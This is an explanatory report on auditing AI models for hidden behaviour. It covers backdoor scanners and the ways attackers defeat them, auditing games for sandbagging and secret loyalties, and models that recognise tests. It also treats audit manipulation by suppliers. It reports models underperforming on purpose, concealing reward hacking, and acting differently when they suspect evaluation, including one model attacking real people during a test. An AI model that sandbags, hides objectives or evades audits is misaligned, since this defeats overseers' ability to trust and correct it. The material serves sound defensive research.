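Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model with an easy task has many spare weights, so a backdoor can spread across them. They add that accuracy may also fall because a larger model gives the detector more features to learn from the same number of examples. For language models, Khilar cites a fall in AUC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially on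 the larger models of the later rounds.

Some detectors overfit, learning peculiarities of their training models that don't carry over to others. One round on language models supplied only 11 labelled models for training. A linear formula with ten or more features can separate almost any 11 models perfectly, however they are labelled, so a perfect score on those 11 would not be evidence that a detector works on other models. Hidden test models expose overfitting, but they don't show how a detector would perform against an attacker whose methods differ from the organisers'. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams needed considerable work to adapt them.

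Language models made up only 194 of the 19,264 models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues call today's largest models an unsolved security challenge, partly because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

### Natural trojans

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Many detectors flagged models that simply made mistakes, and others found adversarial examples, which can look just like triggers.

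Models can also develop "natural" trojans by learning a misleading shortcut from their data, such as associating cows with grass. Someone who notices the shortcut may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. The loan classifier might learn to approve any application for exactly €9,999, because the few past borrowers who asked for that amount all repaid. A scanner that finds this has found a real weakness that the bank should fix, but the auditor would be wrong to accuse the supplier of planting it.

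False alarms may be more common outside the programme. The organisers made their models as accurate and resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could and excluded any that weren't accurate enough, but a bank has to scan whatever its supplier delivers.

### Language-model scanners of 2026

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, generates text from it under 510 settings, and searches the output for recurring strings.

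Next, the scanner puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions. A piece scores well if the model processes it largely separately from the question, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 whose trigger produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). In the cases it missed, either the search for recurring strings had not isolated the trigger or the trigger had not ranked in the top ten.

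The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that alternative words could set off a backdoor.

The last step requires some idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted known types of vulnerability in the model's programs to detect the insecure code, but this method would not reveal a biased loan decision. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss triggers that an owner inserted to identify a model.

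Some backdoors leave no memorised examples to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor of their own. In their method, the auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs the copy and the suspect model on other prompts and looks for the ones where they differ most.

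One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518 groups of test prompts, although mentioning the books was not enough to activate the backdoor. The method also worked on a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice questions.

An auditor can find a trigger this way only if other prompts are close to it in meaning, which is not the case for a random string. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and an auditor's own prompts might include none as close. The method only ranks topics, so the auditor must still decide whether a high rank indicates a trigger. About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% for any model, with or without a trigger. Each audit also requires a new training run.

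Khilar's method, from November, measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, without running the suspect model. These scores alone are weak evidence of a trigger, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model gave similar token rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore fine-tunes about five clean models from the same base and looks for tokens whose scores in the suspect model are unusual by comparison.

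For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small language models, it ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method detects a trace of the trigger, not the backdoor's mechanism, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values. The task was also artificial, and the results don't extend to models much above a billion parameters.

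*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) used a script to summarise the weight changes in one page of tokens. A large language model then read the page along with a brief on what the supplier was supposed to change. The main backdoor made a small code-writing model send its web requests to a different address. The large language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief allowed the new address, it flagged only 1 of the 47. A scanner given only the model can't distinguish an authorised change from a backdoor in this way, because it has no record of what the customer ordered.

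The reader missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address and all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices that modify a model. Its success rates on models it should flag and models it shouldn't averaged 92.8%. A short script that applied fixed rules to the same page averaged 88.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The same reader did better with a page comparing the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, flagging 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so the backdoor must have slightly changed the models' ordinary behaviour.

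### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can remove this leak through training. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned their models with a penalty for differing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. Comparisons of outputs and activations then largely failed, but the best comparison of weights was mostly unaffected.

Reordering the hidden units defeated the weight comparison. The reordered model computes the same function, but an auditor who subtracts the weights position by position is comparing unrelated units. Comparing outputs or activations still worked. No single method resisted both attacks, and an attacker could presumably combine them.

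Khilar and Haselhorst and colleagues also attacked their own detectors:

| Detector | What the attacker did | Detection | Did the backdoor still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Put the backdoor above the scanned layers and filled those layers with noise | 0 of 8 | Yes, every time |
| Khilar | The same, but filled the layers with changes from a clean model | 0 of 8 | Lost in 4 of 8 models |
| Khilar | Penalised the detector's own measure during training | 0 of 8 | Yes, every time |
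| Haselhorst and colleagues | Penalised differences from the clean public model | Topic fell from 1st to between 9th and 86th of 518 | 13% to 48% of the time |

Khilar's most damaging attacks had no downside for the attacker, although the third row covers only two trigger designs, each at four penalty strengths. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it. The attacker could then penalise the new combination too.

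The last row looks better for the auditor because the backdoor worked less than half the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But they tested only one backdoor, and an attacker might accept a 48% success rate if a failed attempt has few consequences. At that setting, the topic had already fallen to 31st place.

Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Bulut tested an attacker who knew the method. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might train the model further until it responds only to the exact trigger and not to near misses.

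### What an alarm means

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor (nobody knows the true figure), and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 1.9%.

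In general, if *b* is the share of models with a backdoor, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

An alarm therefore raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.9%, which justifies investigating the model but is weak evidence for accusing the supplier. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 1 in 19,000.

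For half of a detector's alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,150 clean models without a single false alarm. Bulut's test produced seven false alarms on 320 clean models. At those rates, about 4% of alarms would be correct.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such detectors both raise an alarm, the probability of a backdoor is about 27%, and if three do, it is about 87%. In practice their mistakes probably aren't independent, since a natural trojan could set off all three. If a detector supplies a suspected trigger, the auditor may learn more by testing it on the model and seeing what the model does.

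These figures also assume that the attacker hasn't prepared for the detector. If prepared attackers always evade it, a scan without an alarm leaves the probability unchanged at about 1 in 1,000.

### Removing a trigger nobody has found

A bank might prefer to clean every model it buys, whether or not a scanner finds anything. TrojAI tested this as well, and scored each method on a backdoored model by its "fidelity":

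fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept).

For a clean model, only the second factor counts. A simple weight-pruning method scored 0.52. The attack still worked 24% of the time, and pruning cut the accuracy of clean models to about half. Pruning redundant units may therefore be a more damaging defence against stealth attacks than it sounds. The best image method that Reese and colleagues describe uses 300 reference images to correct the model's activations as it runs. It scored 0.94, though the attack still succeeded 7% of the time.

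Since *Sleeper Agents*, researchers have found that removing one backdoor from a language model can weaken others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with eight backdoors, most of which they had planted themselves. They removed a backdoor by training the model on text in which the backdoor's trigger was followed by ordinary output. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Further training on clean text alone had no such effect.

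A defender could therefore plant a backdoor, remove it, and hope that unknown ones disappear with it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar strategy. But when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoor, two that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", almost always still worked. Some of the original sleeper agents had this kind of backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues could measure what survived because they knew all eight triggers. A bank that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone, and Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a treated model is completely clean. Treatment can also reduce the accuracy of a model that never had a backdoor. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the bank treats only the models that set off the detector in the example, about 53 of every 54 treated models will never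 have had one.

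## What auditors find when a language model hides its behaviour

Scanners for fixed triggers look for traces of a particular phrase or pattern. A language model can also hide a behaviour that no single phrase sets off, such as favouring one broker's customers or deliberately doing badly in tests. Suppose the bank has switched to a language model that drafts loan decisions from applicants' letters, and an auditor questions it for a week and finds nothing wrong. How much the auditor can conclude from this depends on how often such an audit would miss a hidden behaviour.

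### The auditing game

Researchers use auditing games to measure how much an audit method misses. A red team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. A blue team then has a limited time to find it, without knowing what the behaviour is or how the red team trained the model. The researchers compare the blue team's report with the behaviour the red team trained into the model.

If some of the models in the game are honest, the researchers can also count false alarms. They can't make either count in a test on ordinary models, because nobody knows the right answers. Such a test also shows only how well a method works on models that weren't designed to defeat it, whereas a red team tries to defeat it, as a dishonest supplier would.

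In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four blue teams different levels of access to a model that practised reward hacking, which means getting high marks in training by exploiting faults in the marking. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret, so it requires access to the model's internals. The exercise included no honest models built to look suspicious, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

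### Searching for models that underperform

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a harder version of the game. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Their red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed in tests, unless a password was present. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits and padded the third to look larger than it was. The blue team of three or four people had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

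| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Blue team's suspicion, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it underperform on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Left it honest, but with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Left it honest, but prone to switching languages | 91% | 49% |
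| Yew | Padded a small honest model to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team read the models' answers, had AI agents look for suspicious mistakes, and tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability. It could also use probes on the models' activations, but it couldn't train the models. After 160 person-hours it had classified one of the five correctly. Its report named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably overstated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% on a sandbagger to win.)

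Cedar went undetected because the red team had trained it to answer as a much smaller model would. Its mistakes looked like those of a real, weaker model, so reading them revealed nothing odd. The honest models, however, aroused suspicion. One AI agent thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on a set of science questions was suspiciously close to 50%. Yew was a copy of a small model, with extra layers added that did nothing. The auditors already had that small model as a trusted reference, but they were 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging.

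The probes, which were trained to recognise deception, did better and pointed to Cedar on many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Because the team had probe results, phase one did not test black-box access alone, although Sheshadri and colleagues cite the game as evidence that such access was insufficient.

The team did worse than if it had called every model honest, which would have been right for three of the five. But with only five models, tossing a coin for each would also get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the methods are worse than guessing. The red team's effort also mattered a lot. In a trial game with simpler models, a blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and raised no false alarms.

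In phase two, the team could train the models and had another 80 person-hours. For each task it tried, it took one correct solution written by a stronger model and repeatedly trained the suspect model on it. Cedar's scores rose above the level that the password unlocked, and the team correctly flagged it. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But it ran out of time before it could do the same for the hacking challenges, and it cleared Oak. In the end, it classified two of the five models correctly.

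When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on Oak after the game, Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13 points, so the training presumably taught Oak something new as well as restoring what it had hidden. The method is a poor detector of hidden ability because training on the example can also raise the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks.

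Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend removing possible sandbagging rather than relying on detection. Removal may be enough for the bank. To find out whether the model can infer an applicant's religion from a letter, the auditor can train a copy on one correct inference and test it again. If the copy then succeeds, the bank should treat the ability as real, whether the model was hiding it, had never used it, or learned it from the example.

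The example has to come from the task in question. Training Cedar on one task usually restored its performance on others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues also warn that both sandbaggers followed a simple learned rule about when to fail. A model that underperforms to pursue some goal might do well during training, so that training changes little, and then underperform again.

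*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why questions alone didn't expose Cedar. A model that can tell two inputs apart can always ignore the difference and answer as a weaker model would. If it imitates the weaker model exactly, no list of questions can separate the two. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one in the same way, because it must give the same answer to inputs it can't tell apart, and an examiner who can tell them apart will notice. A test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but it can't show that the model lacks one unless the model cooperates.

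Cedar's imitation wasn't exact, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but the blue team still failed to see the difference. The theorem is also consistent with phase two, because in Mahran's framework a model with retrained weights is a different model, and its answers can reveal what the original's concealed.

### A model with a secret loyalty

Unlike a sandbagger, which hides something it can do, a model with a secret loyalty covertly advances one party's interests and otherwise behaves normally. Lamerton and Roger built models of this kind in three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each encouraged extreme and harmful acts in favour of a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that could help that politician.

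The behaviour was selective. It appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and in at most 1% when the conversation concerned a different politician. An ordinary backdoor, which gives a fixed response to a fixed phrase, worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000.

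The researchers then varied how much the auditor knew, using five levels. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they also knew that models can have secret loyalties. At the third, they also knew what activated the behaviour. At the fourth, they knew who benefited but not what activated the behaviour, and at the fifth they knew both.

Five methods with fixed prompts, including direct questioning and starting the model's answer for it, produced no confirmed detections at the first three levels in 3,150 responses from seven trained models. When the auditor knew the beneficiary, the methods did little better. The highest detection rate was 17% of responses, from direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model. In models whose training data contained a smaller share of loyal examples, no method exceeded about 3%.

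Lamerton and Roger also tested the models without fixed prompts, using Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. At the first three levels, Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from those without the loyalty training. At the fifth level, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations, but the same model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor who had tested only the suspect model might have taken the 40% as proof that it had been trained to be loyal.

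Auditors can avoid this mistake by testing other beneficiaries too. When the researchers gave the fixed-prompt methods both the condition and the politician, the methods detected loyal behaviour in 18% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. In principle, an auditor could search for an unknown loyalty by comparing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition. Testing 50 of each, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 50,000 conversations. The bank could shorten the list, since few people besides its brokers, its car dealers and the supplier have much to gain from a biased loan assistant.

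Reading the training data worked better. The researchers had another language model rate 100 random conversations from each training set on a scale from 1 to 5. In the set where 12.5% of the conversations were loyal examples, it gave seven the top rating, and five of those were loyal examples. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were loyal examples, and at about 3%, one of the three was.

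These numbers are small. A random sample of 100 conversations from the first set would include about 12 loyal examples, so the reader gave its top rating to fewer than half of the loyal ones. Still, Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. The examples were also easy to recognise because they showed a model openly encouraging extreme acts. A poisoned set of loan files might contain only reasonable-looking approvals that happen to favour one broker. Lamerton and Roger cite poisoning methods that might evade such a check entirely.

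### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People can play an auditing game only once with the same models, because afterwards they know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the blue team with an AI agent, which they could run as often as they liked. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and another was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

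The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model at some length and then made ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time.

The best tools only sent inputs and read outputs. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the answers. One of them raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%, and the rate with two others exceeded 50%. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or changed the models' activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

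The agent often used its tools poorly. It never called one particular tool in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Sometimes a tool showed the agent the right evidence, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. In other runs, a tool that pushed models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false lead. A stronger agent or a human expert might make better use of the same information.

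The agent also counted as successful if just one of its ten guesses was correct, with no penalty for the other nine. A regulator would soon stop trusting an auditor who made ten accusations, nine of them false. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the figures don't show what the agent would report about a model without one.

On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of model could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

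### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. The later experiments put that argument to the test.

| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Different access for each team | 3 of 4 teams found the objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Prompts, transcripts and probes; 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models right |
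| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Training as well; 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 models right |
| Lamerton and Roger, beneficiary unknown | Fixed prompts | No detections |
| Lamerton and Roger, beneficiary known | Fixed prompts | 0% to 17% of responses |
| Lamerton and Roger, training data | 100 random conversations per training set | Loyal examples found in all three sets |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | An AI agent with ten guesses | 35.5% of runs |
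| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | The same agent with automated prompting | 58.0% of runs |

The results support Casper and colleagues' conclusion that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, at least for models trained to conceal their behaviour. Black-box methods missed Cedar, and they missed the secret loyalties when auditors had no inside knowledge. The results give less support to the idea that looking inside a model makes up for these failures. Probes helped against Cedar but failed on Oak, and the best black-box tools in the benchmark beat every tool that used activations.

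The most useful access was permission to train the model and to read its training data. Casper and colleagues had listed both among the advantages of deeper access. The benchmark didn't test either, so its finding that black-box tools did best doesn't justify refusing auditors either form of access. A regulator should ask for the training data explicitly, since "white-box access" may not include it.

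The supplier needn't hand over its weights for this. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. That should let them train the model on one correct example and test it again. Even some of the benchmark's "black-box" tools need more access than a customer has, because the auditor must be able to write the start of the model's answer or remove the usual chat format. The bank should check that its contract allows the necessary access before the audit begins.

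None of the experiments cleanly isolates the effect of access. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had already spent 160 hours on the same five models when it got permission to train them, so some of its improvement may have come from the extra time. The study had only one blue team, and a better one might have trusted the probes and caught Cedar in phase one.

Researchers also planted all the behaviours, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave traces that make a model easier to audit than one whose behaviour emerged on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it, so auditors can't catch the model by reading its reasoning. An audit report shouldn't present any of these success rates as the probability that the auditor would have caught a hidden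 behaviour in the bank's model.

### Models that recognise a test

An auditor also has to assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the audit. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, can undermine this assumption. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts it with evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. If a model is invariant, its awareness does not make the audit less reliable.

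Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in a share *s* of the auditor's cases. The auditor then measures

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

In real use, the model may suspect a test much less often, so its overall rate moves towards *b*. If *a* and *b* differ, the auditor's figure is wrong there, and a larger sample won't correct it.

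Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

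In the worst case, a model that can recognise tests would make most of an audit worthless. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. The usual calculation puts the rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of cases and always behaves well when it does, only about 40 of the tests measure how often it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. The auditor can then claim, with the same confidence, only that this rate is below about 7.2%.

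A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, and Anthropic measured something closer to acting on it. In cheema's account, an AI investigator examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge looked for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how the behaviour changed, or by how much, and an auditor would need that information to correct a test result.

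Auditors can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

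A simple experiment can measure how a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. A test that included this line would have understated the newer model's cheating by a factor of nearly five, though the experiment covers only one task and peralice calls the work very tentative.

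In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that suppressing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated repeats that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A model that believes nothing is real may behave worse in a test than it would in use. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate, or dismiss misbehaviour because the model thought it was in a test.

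Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for developers, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with this problem. They could then look for internal signs that a model is treating a case as a probable test, even when its output doesn't mention one, and alter its activations to see how its behaviour changes. Apollo Research would benefit from more access, and several of its staff co-wrote the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, but the argument seems sound. Evaluators with only black-box access can run the same case with and without an announcement that it is a test, but this comparison can miss the problem. If the model already treats nearly every case as a probable test, the announcement changes almost nothing, and the two results will match even if the model would behave quite differently in real use.

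Unlike most laboratories, the bank can copy recent letters from real applicants, change the one detail it wants to test, and mix the copies in with the daily post. If the model can't distinguish the copies from the other letters, it will classify both as tests at the same rate, and the auditor's figure will apply to real use whatever the values of *a* and *b*. Bank staff would have to make sure that no invented applicant received a loan.

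## When the provider gives the auditor different answers

The bank hides the test from the model by mixing invented letters into its daily post. If the loan classifier runs on the supplier's servers, the bank may also have to hide the test from the supplier, who could otherwise give the auditor better answers than customers get (audit manipulation). Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors currently have to announce an audit in advance, so the supplier often doesn't need to guess when it starts.

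### Volkswagen and Meta

The best-known precedent comes from vehicle emissions testing. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure, according to the agency's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

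Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because the cars were clean under test conditions. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University raised the first doubts in 2014, after measuring the cars' emissions in use. The regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration meant only for certification tests. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

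A more recent case comes from a Reuters investigation of internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Japanese regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads, to check how many scam ads the company was running. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, the searches turned up fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and none on the last four days. Japan didn't introduce the advertiser checks that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other countries.

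Meta replied that this wasn't misleading, because it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. If so, the regulators saw accurate search results, whereas Volkswagen's test results didn't reflect how its cars performed on the road. But the regulators could no longer use those results to estimate how many scam ads remained under other keywords, because a sample can't be relied on to represent the rest when the company being measured knows which items are in it.

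### Misleading explanations

Some of the earliest research on this deception concerned explanations. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company being sued over unfair decisions by a group of people who want to know how its model made them. The company answers with a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions but treats men and women more equally than the model does. Aïvodji and colleagues called this fairwashing and wrote an algorithm that searches for such lists by penalising disagreement with the model, unfairness and length.

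They tried it on a model that predicts from census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases. The shares of men and women with a positive prediction differed by 0.13 under the model but by only 0.058 under the list. The gap shrank by more than half because the list gave different answers from the model in the other 9.2% of cases. Making the explanation of a single refusal look fair was even easier. For every rejected woman they examined, the algorithm found rules that gave the same refusal and showed no unfairness among similar people.

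*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations built to make an unfair model look fair to a group that sued also work for people outside that group, and even for other models. The researchers expect detection to be difficult in practice. An auditor can avoid the problem by measuring fairness from the model's decisions rather than the provider's explanations, provided the decisions are genuine. Later papers also use "fairwashing" for giving auditors false answers.

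### How few answers a supplier has to change

The auditor of the loan classifier might measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. If *p*₁ is the approval rate among men in the audit set and *p*₀ the rate among women, the gap is

*d* = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

The auditor chooses a tolerance ε and passes the classifier if *d* lies between −ε and ε.

Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and allows a gap of up to 0.05 between their approval rates. The classifier would approve 112 men (56%) and 100 women (50%), so the gap is 0.06 and the classifier should fail. If the provider reports one approved man as refused, the men's reported rate drops by 1/200, or 0.005. Reporting one refused woman as approved narrows the gap by the same amount. These two false answers reduce the gap to 0.05, and the classifier passes.

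In general, one false answer changes the gap by 1 divided by the size of that applicant's group, so it has the largest effect in the smaller group. If that group has *n*_min members, the supplier must falsify at least

*m* = (|*d*| − ε) × *n*_min

answers, rounded up. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove this bound and point out that unbalanced audit sets make manipulation much easier. To hide an excess of 0.10, the supplier needs 20 false answers if the 400 applications are balanced, but only four if just 40 of them come from women. An auditor who copies the make-up of the bank's customers may therefore be making the supplier's work easier.

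The parity gap is also easy to manipulate because it does not depend on whether the answers are correct. The provider can change the answers for applicants close to the cut-off, for whom either answer would look reasonable.

### Canary queries

To catch false answers, the auditor can include canary queries, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the supplier falsifies *m* of *n* answers, a given canary is among them with probability *m*/*n*, unless the supplier has recognised it and left it alone. Let *q* be the probability that the supplier fails to recognise a canary. Each canary then catches the supplier with probability *qm*/*n*, and the chance that at least one of *k* canaries does so is

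1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

If two of 400 answers are false and the supplier can't recognise any of the 100 canaries, the chance of catching the supplier is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. This formula treats the canaries as independent draws. An exact count, with 100 different canaries among the 400 questions, gives about 44%. Even when a quarter of the audit consists of canaries, then, the supplier is more likely than not to escape detection. By the same formula, the chance of catching the supplier falls to 33% if *q* is 0.8, 22% if it is 0.5, and about 5% if it is 0.1. If the supplier recognises every canary, the chance is zero.

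Godinot and colleagues suggest that the auditor could get the true answers by paying people to label the questions or by using the provider's public service. The public service is the better source because it shows the answers customers get, and a mismatch with those is much harder to excuse. A mismatch with a human label may be an honest mistake, since the label only shows what the classifier should have decided.

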